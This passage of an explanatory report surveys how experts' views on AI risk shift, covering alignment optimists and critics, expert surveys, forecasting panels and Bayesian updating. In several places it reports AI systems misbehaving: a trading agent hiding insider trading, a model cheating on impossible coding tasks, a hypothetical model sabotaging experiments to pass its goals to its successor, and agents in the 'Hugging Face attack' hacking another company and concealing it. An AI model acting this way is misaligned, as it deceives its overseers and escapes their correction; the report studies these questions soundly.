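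Chan, however, considered misuse a larger risk than before, because a slower transition would give people more time to misuse powerful AI. He also still doubted that simple methods would keep working as AI improved. When a reader remarked that his list could almost summarise how the views of the average person working on AI risk in the San Francisco Bay Area had changed, Chan agreed that this was roughly right.

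Jan Leike has been publicly optimistic since 2022. In a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he discussed the OpenAI team he then co-led, which aimed to align superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike now works at Anthropic.

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable, although early models trained with reinforcement learning had worried him. But he identifies a hard problem that nobody has solved. Researchers can still read and understand most of what models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Leike's colleagues spent much of 2025 on a version of this problem, supervising difficult tasks that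 have no clear right answer, and he reports that they made little progress.

Other researchers have also become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an overview from spring 2026, reports one estimate that fell from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have also been better aligned, but argues that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often but can do ten times as much damage when it does, the expected damage is five times greater.

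### The case for alignment by default

In late 2025, alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further than the others, arguing that alignment was more or less happening by default and that existing methods would probably be enough. He said he was "fairly convinced" of this and becoming more so.

His main evidence was that models kept getting better at doing what their developers intended as companies added more reinforcement learning, whereas the older arguments had predicted strange and ruthless goals. He also reinterpreted an experiment in which a trading agent built on ChatGPT used inside information and then covered it up. In his view, the agent's managers had hinted that they wanted this, and the agent almost never did it when the instructions clearly discouraged it. He also cited a 2025 experiment in which Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector in training a model and reduced its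 rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

For more powerful AI, Garriga-Alonso relied on a chain of supervision, in which people align one model, use it to help align a slightly more capable one, and so on. Whether this works depends heavily on how reliable each link is. If each model passes on its values correctly 99% of the time, and errors are permanent, the chance of getting through 20 generations is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 90% per generation, it falls to 12%. Garriga-Alonso answered that errors would not be permanent, because people would notice a misaligned model and do better with the next one, as engineers do when a bridge falls.

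Readers disputed Garriga-Alonso's view of current models. One described asking ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and getting invented ones. Garriga-Alonso tried the same document, found that ChatGPT supplied a quotation from elsewhere when it couldn't read the file, and called the problem "a bit of an update". Another reader pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks, even when the prompt asked it to report that a task was impossible. Garriga-Alonso later added a note calling one of his footnotes naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

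Garriga-Alonso came closest of these researchers to no longer worrying about alignment, but even he thought the world would be "in terrible shape" if all alignment researchers quit. He considered the current level of effort sufficient and thought other people could turn to other problems, such as bioterrorism and animal suffering.

### Hubinger's answer

Hubinger had seen the same models and agreed that they behaved well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average human would, it would be a close call. The disagreement was about whether good behaviour so far is evidence about the difficult cases.

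He described three risks. The first is that people will have to supervise systems smarter than they are. The second is that a model can adopt undesirable personalities from its training text, which are easy to recognise today but may be much harder to recognise in a more capable model. The third is that training on long tasks, such as running a business, may directly reward a system for gathering resources and preserving itself. He thought each was less than 50% likely to lead to catastrophe.

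Hubinger's strongest reply to Garriga-Alonso was that a misaligned model wouldn't need to seize power. If its makers used it to help design the next model, it could quietly pass on its own goals, perhaps by reversing the result of a few experiments. The error would then be permanent, and the bridge comparison would fail, because a fallen bridge has no part in designing its replacement. Garriga-Alonso answered that researchers could use several independent checks, including other AI models and tools that examine a network's internal activity. Hubinger welcomed those tools, but thought researchers might find out that a model was misaligned and still not know how to fix it.

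Hubinger also argued that because AI improves exponentially, the gap between each model and its successor keeps growing, and supervision gets harder. Another participant, who had worked on an index of AI capabilities, replied that this depends on the unit. If successive models can complete tasks lasting 1, 2, 4 and then 8 hours, the gaps in hours grow, but each model always handles tasks twice as long as the last one could. On a rating scale like the one chess players use, progress has been roughly steady, so each new model beats its predecessor about as often as before. Neither measure directly shows whether a weaker system can check a stronger one's work, which is what matters for supervision.

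*An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, written in early 2026 from a sceptic's point of view, raises a similar doubt. It concedes that the new optimism has some real basis, but attributes most of the trust in current models to their being too weak to seize power. If that is right, the trust should shrink as the models become more capable, even if they continue to behave well.

### Bostrom and the cost of delay

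In a 2026 working paper on when to build superintelligence, Nick Bostrom argued that people now alive could have good reason to accept a high risk of catastrophe. He compared building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. This argument may make Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* did much to spread the worry about controlling AI, look like another convert to optimism.

Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and that a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, building it gives that person an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years. This exceeds 40 years if *p* is below about 97%.

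Bostrom didn't argue that the probability of catastrophe, an input to this calculation, had fallen. His result comes from counting only people alive today. If future generations count too, extinction is a vastly greater loss, and there is far more reason to be patient. Even counting only people alive today, he often favoured reaching the threshold quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment to make the system safer. He had changed how he weighed delay, at least for that paper, but not his estimate of the danger, so this isn't a reversal under the definition used here.

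### Those who grew more pessimistic

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the largest shift in the other direction, toward pessimism. In 2000, aged about 20, he co-founded an institute to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He then believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, so he thought building one carried very little risk. Within a few years he had concluded that intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a mind could be brilliant and indifferent to people. His institute, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began working on making AI safe.

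Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind early in his career because of an argument, not because a machine had surprised him, and his new view went against the purpose of his own organisation. His pessimism deepened over the next two decades, as MIRI failed to find a solution and companies built ever more capable networks that nobody understood. By 2022 he considered humanity's chances very poor, and in a 2025 book with his colleague Nate Soares he argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die.

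Turner knows this history well but draws a different lesson from it. He thinks MIRI failed partly because its assumptions about how AI would work were wrong, so its failure is weak evidence that alignment is hard. When he read Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that it "made me more optimistic", because so many of the reasons seemed to him to be vague analogies.

Others became gloomier for more practical reasons. *Have we already lost?* (2026) records one safety researcher's growing pessimism since 2024, although its answer to the title question is no. It also lists reasons for hope, including that simple alignment methods had lasted longer than some people expected and that models were still bad at acting covertly.

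One participant in the debate over alignment by default had become more pessimistic because his timeline had lengthened. He expected that, with more time, a new design would replace today's language models, and that their readable chains of thought might disappear with them. LeCun also expects something else to replace language models. If LeCun is right, much of the evidence that reassures the optimists is about the wrong kind of AI.

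### After the Hugging Face attack

Shah's interview, Leike's post and Garriga-Alonso's essay all came before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, but the attack is relevant to their claims.

The attack damaged Garriga-Alonso's case most. He had dismissed concerns about data centre security, partly because companies could isolate their software in sandboxes, and he had described current models as nice and somewhat naive. The attack also weakened the assurance about covert action in *Have we already lost?*, since by Hinton's account the agents worked together and hid what they were doing.

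Turner's distinction holds up better. The agents were trying to get higher test scores, which looks like an extreme case of completing a task in an unintended way and doesn't show that they had been hiding a long-term plan. Shah had predicted that problems would become visible while people could still correct them, and this one did. But OpenAI noticed only after its models had broken into another company, and Shah's optimism depends on developers catching such failures before they become too large to undo.

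## How often do experts change their minds about AI risk?

Nobody has a good figure, because most surveys of AI researchers sample different people each time. The available data suggest that the field's timelines shortened sharply around 2023, while its estimates of the danger stayed level or fell slightly. They also suggest that people with firm views rarely give them up after hearing the other side.

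### Why famous cases can't settle it

Hinton and Bengio made news because they changed their minds. Journalists have little reason to write about a researcher who thought AI was dangerous in 2015 and still thinks so, or about one who has never worried.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of 10,000 researchers reverse their views. Journalists write about half of those 100 people, and about one in 1,000 of the other 9,900. The public then reads about 50 researchers who changed their minds and about 10 who did not. Five in six experts would seem to have reversed their views, although only 1% had.

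The direction of a change of mind probably matters too, because warnings spread further than reassurance. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano was not newly worried, since he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023. Turner and Chan explained their growing optimism in online essays read mostly by other people in the field.

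### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of the field. It asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares three rounds of the survey.

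| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Year when the chance of such AI reaches 50% | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The forecast date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier over the next 14 months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers. The date is the year when the average of all the curves reaches 50%, not the median respondent's answer.

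*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that the shift isn't real updating, because forecasters have long tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. That habit would keep the distance constant, but the respondents' estimate fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. They started well outside the usual range and moved into it, which looks more like a reaction to events.

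For the risk question, respondents had to assume that such AI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers therefore measure conditional risk, not p(doom), and expecting such AI sooner would not necessarily change them.

Opinion shifted somewhat even though the median stayed at 5%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can stay on one of them while opinion shifts on either side. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, and the median would have doubled to 10% if slightly more had done so. By 2023 that share had fallen to 38%, and the mean from 14% to 9%. On this question, the field became slightly less worried during the year in which Hinton and Bengio publicly warned about AI risk.

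In other respects, researchers had become more concerned since 2016. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports the median probabilities from 2016 as 20% for an "extremely good" outcome and 5% for an "extremely bad" one. The median for an "extremely good" outcome had halved by 2022. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

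### How far to trust the surveys

The wording of the question greatly affects the answers. In 2023, half the respondents were given probabilities and named the year by which human-level AI would be that likely. Their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half were given years and estimated the probability for each, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. That gap is larger than the whole change between 2022 and 2023, but the change is still meaningful because both surveys used both wordings.

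Experts also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same as every task. Their estimate rose from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116 in 2023. The 2023 estimate was still almost 70 years later than the one for tasks.

The extinction questions have a similar problem. In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. The median answer was 5% for two of them and 10% for the third, which asked only about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. A specific cause can't be more likely than all the causes together, so differences of this size may reflect little more than phrasing.

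Response rates were around 15%, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a good reason to doubt that worried researchers were simply more likely to answer. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The invitation described the survey only as being about the future of AI progress, and the $50 that AI Impacts paid respondents should have attracted people with no special interest in the danger.

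Self-selection can have a much larger effect when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, an audience at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey, ten times the researchers' median.

A separate survey in 2019 used the same five outcomes, and 524 of 2,652 researchers responded. Their median probability for the worst outcome was 2%, so even the steady 5% figure depends somewhat on who runs the survey and when.

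The surveys also found that people's timelines did not differ significantly by years in the field or number of citations, and that seniority had little effect on their estimate of the worst outcome. The timeline comparisons had only 36 to 65 people per group, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond, so the people most like Hinton and Bengio are underrepresented.

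AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024 and described the results in October 2025 as "coming soon". Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

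*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys had different questions and different respondents.

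### Counting changes instead of averages

Surveys of this kind cannot count reversals, however well they are run. Each round of the AI Impacts survey went to people who had published in the previous year, so newcomers to the field could shift the average without anyone changing their mind. The average could also stay the same while many people changed their minds in opposite directions.

The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If the same people had answered both times, anywhere from 10% to 86% of them could have crossed that threshold. The lower figure assumes that nobody moved above it, and the higher one that all of the original 48% dropped below it while a different 38% rose to take their place.

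A panel, which puts the same question to the same people more than once, avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project that tracks the forecasts of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

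The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first repeat of a question, asked in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Panellists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panellist assigned probabilities to the levels, and the institute calculated the average level these implied.

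The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These slight rises don't show how many individuals changed their forecasts substantially. Among the 264 people in the two groups who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than that, and 11% (about 29 people) fell by more.

Some of the 26% probably didn't change their minds, because a person who divides 100% among ten levels will not give exactly the same answer nine months later. The question was also about AI's importance, not its danger, so a panellist who moved from level 7 to level 9 may have been expecting cures for diseases. The second round closed in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. The 26% figure is the closest available measure of how often experts change their minds about AI, but it doesn't measure how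 often they reverse their views on risk.

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first full report, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts. An expert can therefore change their forecast a lot and still hold a view that many colleagues already held.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute had earlier tried to make experts change their minds. Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes a four-month tournament in 2022 in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for both accuracy and persuasive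 reasoning.

The groups finished far apart. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times higher, and the existential risk specialists' was 4.75%. Few participants had changed their minds, despite the prizes.

You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* attributes the deadlock to a difference in method. One side gave more weight to what is special about AI, and the other to how rarely technologies have caused catastrophes. If so, exchanging facts about AI would not have helped much, because the participants disagreed about which facts were relevant.

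By 2025, some of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. On four tests, the superforecasters had given the results that AI systems achieved an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

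The more worried group was therefore less wrong about AI's progress. But across all the subjects in the tournament, neither group was clearly more accurate, and the people who did best on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. This is understandable because the AI questions covered how fast AI would progress, not whether people will keep control of it.

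The newer panel has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the spring of 2026, its experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Soon after an earlier round, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, results on a coding benchmark also passed the experts' median forecast. Forecasters who keep making the same kind of error evidently adjust their timelines too little.

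### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament covered many threats, so a participant might have spent little time on AI. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to test whether more thorough argument would help. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal Risk Analysis later published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

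The researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were worried, all of them experts in a relevant field. The other eleven were sceptics, mainly superforecasters. Over about eight weeks, the two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

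Their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100 were as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Worried participants** | 25% | 20% |
| **Sceptics** | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate changed by five percentage points and the sceptics' by 0.02 percentage points, in each case about a fifth of the starting estimate. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

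Each side could summarise the other's case well, so the researchers concluded that the disagreement was not mainly due to misunderstanding. Nor was it mainly about what would happen in the next few years. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030, and one of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

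An example with invented figures shows why answering even a good question may do so little to narrow a disagreement. A sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that evaluators will find this ability, and would put the risk at 1% if they did and 0.02% if they did not. The sceptic's overall estimate is therefore 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.02%, or about 0.12%. A worried expert thinks the finding has a 40% chance and would put the risk at 26% with it and 16% without it, for an overall estimate of 20%. If evaluators do find the ability, the sceptic's estimate rises about eightfold, which is a large change by ordinary standards. Yet the gap between the two grows from about 20 percentage points to 25, because the expert's estimate also rises, from 20% to 26%.

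The researchers found that longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. The groups differed on how long AI would take to far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI would go badly was therefore about how soon it would happen and how severe it would be.

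These differences rested on more general ones. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

The study is good evidence that intelligent people can understand each other's arguments about AI and still disagree. It is weaker evidence about experts in general, because the researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly and were presumably the hardest to persuade. The participants were also reacting mostly to arguments, whereas Hinton and Bengio said the performance of new machines had changed their minds.

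### Conversations, reading and familiarity

People without settled views may be easier to influence. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them picked at random from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the standard arguments about AI risk and discussed the researchers' objections. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that when Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

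*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted replied, so the figure represents about 42 researchers. That would be 43% of the original 97 even if everyone else was unaffected. About 12 said they had done something new at work as a result.

The replies came before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have caused the effect. But there was no comparison group, and the person asking had given up time to interview them, which may have encouraged polite answers. A "lasting effect" can also be much smaller than a reversal. A researcher who had never heard of the alignment problem and now found it interesting could truthfully report one. Gates found weak evidence that the interviews had more effect on people new to the subject, which would help explain why one conversation apparently had more effect than the institute's study did in eight weeks.

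In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tested a shorter intervention. He surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning, about 10% of those he contacted, and randomly assigned each of them one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Agreement with nine statements about AI barely changed, and the shift towards concern was too small to distinguish from chance. Random assignment makes this a better test of causation than Gates's interviews, but only 87 people continued past the reading, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

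Field's main finding concerned familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Only 21% of respondents knew at least a fair amount about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

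Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. The correlation would also appear if worried people read the literature, or if a third factor, such as joining a community concerned with AI risk, leads people both to worry and to read it. His sample included a small group of safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. They knew the concepts and were much more worried than the rest, so they could have produced part of the correlation on their own.

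In the AI Impacts data, Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This is consistent with Field's data but doesn't establish the cause. Those who had hardly thought about AI risk still gave a median of 5%, so people unfamiliar with the arguments aren't usually certain that AI is safe.

### A comparison with philosophers of religion

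Philosophers of religion, too, can spend whole careers on a question they may have answered before they began. For *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018), Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion how their personal beliefs and their work had affected each other. Many traced their views to their upbringing and education, though some had moved toward or away from religious belief. Her method can reveal changes that an anonymous average would hide, but it relies on people's memories and leaves out anyone who changed their mind and left the field.

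The number of people who start on each side also distorts any count of how many switch in each direction. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 72% of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. If a tenth of the believers and a tenth of the non-believers in a group of 100 such specialists changed their minds, about seven people would lose their faith and three would gain it. Deconversions would outnumber conversions by more than two to one, even though both groups were equally likely to change.

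Most people who choose a career in alignment are worried when they start, so more of them can become optimistic than can become alarmed, while most people who build AI start out fairly calm and have more room to become alarmed. We would therefore expect reversals like Turner's among alignment researchers and Hinton's among builders even if the evidence favoured neither side. It would be fairer to compare the proportion of worried researchers who became calm with the proportion of calm researchers who became worried, but nobody has yet collected the data.

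## Why did the change come so late, and was it rational?

Hinton and Bengio were right to shorten their timelines sharply once chatbots did things they had thought were decades away. But published results had given them reason to begin doing so about three years earlier, and the arguments for concern were older. In 1959, Good had raised the possibility of machines exterminating humanity, and Bostrom and Russell had each written a book making the case for concern before 2020. In a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton said he had been "quite slow to understand some of the risks", which other people had recognised 20 years before. He explained that the worry had seemed silly because networks were then so much worse than people at vision and language.

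Separating timelines from conditional risk helps explain why the change came so late. Suppose a builder accepts Russell's argument and puts the conditional risk at 20%, but sees only a 2% chance that superhuman AI will arrive within 20 years. The risk over that period is 0.4%. If a better argument doubled the conditional risk, the total would still be under 1%. But if seeing a chatbot raised the builder's 2% estimate to 38%, the total would rise to 7.6% without any new argument about control. This fits Hinton well, since he had already had doubts about control for years.

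### How one result can justify a large change

A rise from 2% to 38% sounds like panic, but one observation can justify it. The standard rule for revising a probability, Bayes' rule, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who gives human-level AI within 20 years a 2% chance holds odds of 2 to 98. They then see a result that is 30 times more likely if the claim is true:

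(2 / 98) × 30 = 60 / 98

Odds of 60 to 98 are a probability of 60/158, or about 38%. Anyone who accepted the 2% prior and the likelihood ratio of 30 but moved only to 5% to seem level-headed would be making a mistake.

Someone who uses a chatbot for months sees thousands of impressive answers, but each one doesn't multiply the odds by 30. Two independent results that did so would bring the probability to 95%. The answers aren't independent, however. After one good essay from ChatGPT, most people would expect the next to be good too, so they would learn little from it. Most of the evidence comes from the first few encounters, which is one innocent reason a change of mind can be sudden.

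People can also reasonably disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks fluent language requires little intelligence would expect good chatbots whether or not human-level AI was close. If the ratio is 2 instead of 30, the same chatbot raises a 2% probability to only about 4%. LeCun reacted to GPT-4 in roughly this way.

### The averaging rule

The calculation also limits how predictable the result can have been. Call the claim *H* and the result *E*. Before seeing the result, a consistent person's belief must satisfy

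P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*)

The last term can't be negative, so P(*E*) is at most 2% divided by 38%, or about 5%. A person who thought such a chatbot was more likely than that to appear should have had an estimate above 2%.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, a May 2023 essay. He had noticed that whenever a new model came out, many people who had not been worried became much more worried. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected AI to improve about that much, they should have been worried already.

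A rational person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by probability. Someone who sees a 50% chance of later reaching 38% should therefore already be at 19% or higher, even if every other outcome would take them to zero. Likewise, nobody should see more than a 50% chance that their estimate will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

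The rule allows people to predict which way their beliefs will probably move. A person who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, will probably become more confident. The 1% chance of falling 99 points to zero balances the 99% chance of rising one point.

Carlsmith borrowed another example from Katja Grace, who also led the AI Impacts surveys. A passenger on a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downriver, and expects to see a sign after one mile if there is no waterfall. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. The risk of death is therefore 8%, and it will probably rise to 10% after one mile, when no sign appears. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is likely and probably survivable can expect to grow more worried in the same way as it gets closer. But a passenger whose estimate jumps from 8% to 50% when no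 sign appears must have learned something else or started with the wrong number.

Carlsmith concluded that his original estimate of AI risk had probably just been wrong. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI was developed. But when he imagined actually facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate. By the rule, he should have thought an increase that large less than 50% likely when he wrote the report.

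His advice in that situation was to say "oops" and move to the better estimate. Someone who has gone from one in a million to 20% has almost certainly broken the rule somewhere, but the old number may have been the only mistake, so the lateness of the change is not an argument against the new view.

Under the same rule, a large fall from a high estimate can be fairly predictable, while a large rise from a low one has to come as a surprise. One estimate in the earlier discussion of optimists fell from 40–50% to 5–8%, with midpoints of 45% and 6.5%. A person at 45% could consistently have seen up to a 59% chance of dropping to 6.5%, because the remaining 41% could cover outcomes in which disaster became certain. A person at 6.5% could have seen at most a 14% chance of rising to 45%.

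### What people could have foreseen

Consistency is a low standard, because someone who had given ChatGPT a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing by 2023 could follow the averaging rule perfectly and still have ignored good evidence. It is harder to determine what chance an informed person should have given it in, say, 2021.

OpenAI released GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, in 2019, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in 2020. Between the two, its researchers reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. With enough data and computing power, and *N* weights,

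error ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

Each tenfold increase in a model's size cuts its error by about 16%. Then GPT-3, a larger model, was able to translate or do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Anyone who read these results had reason to expect better models once someone paid to train larger ones.

But the formula predicts a model's errors, not its abilities. Nobody could tell from the curve how low the error had to go before a model could explain a new joke or pass a law exam. Suppose that an informed person in 2021 therefore saw only a 25% chance that, within two years, a chatbot would appear that would raise their estimate to 38%. Their estimate should already have been at least 9.5% (25% of 38%), nearly five times the 2% in the example.

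By late 2022, researchers had even less excuse for being surprised. The model underlying ChatGPT had finished training early that year, and OpenAI had been selling developers access to related models. Google had published examples of PaLM explaining jokes in April 2022, about a year before Hinton, who worked there, publicly warned about AI risk.

Researchers could easily judge each system on its own and miss the trend. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini recalls representing Google at a 2019 OpenAI dinner about the implications of GPT-2. He went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable, because he thought the model posed no serious risk. He thinks he was basically right, and he was right about GPT-2. But GPT-2 could be harmless and still be an early step in a period of rapid progress.

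The AI Impacts surveys suggest that late changes of mind were common. Researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, despite GPT-3 and the scaling results, and became much earlier only after ChatGPT. As a group, researchers seem to have reacted more to ChatGPT than to the research behind it.

Bengio had a more personal warning, because in 2018 he could already list several advances that had come sooner than he expected. If a forecaster has used all the available evidence, the next surprise should be about as likely to be a late advance as an early one, at least when the surprises are of similar size. Five surprises in a row would then all be early only about 3% of the time. Such a list exaggerates the pattern, since people are more likely to remember the breakthroughs that arrived than the ones that didn't, but it still gave him a reason to shorten his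 timeline before the next surprise.

The late movers have a fair defence. Forecasts of intelligent machines, including Good's, had been failing since the 1950s, and anyone who discounted them all would have been right for 60 years. That record justified doubt about speculative arguments in 2015, but it was a weaker reason to discount measurements in 2020.

Hinton has another defence. He says that ChatGPT changed the general public's mind, while he changed his own on realising that digital networks have an advantage over brains. The facts behind that realisation were old, since engineers had long copied weights between machines. But the averaging rule assumes that people have already drawn every conclusion from what they know, and nobody has. Hinton's change was partly a late deduction, which is a more forgivable failing than ignoring a measurement.

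### Harder scrutiny for unwelcome evidence

The way people examine evidence can also delay a change of mind, even when they are careful. Thomas Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) starts from a 1979 experiment in which the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder. Both groups became more confident in their original views.

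The participants had read the studies they disliked more closely and found real weaknesses in them. Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, contrasts this with dogmatism, in which a person reasons that a belief is true and that any evidence against it must therefore be misleading. A dogmatist's final opinion depends on which evidence arrived first, and Kelly regards that as clearly unreasonable. But someone who distrusts an argument because of its conclusion, examines it carefully and finds a real flaw has a good reason to reject it.

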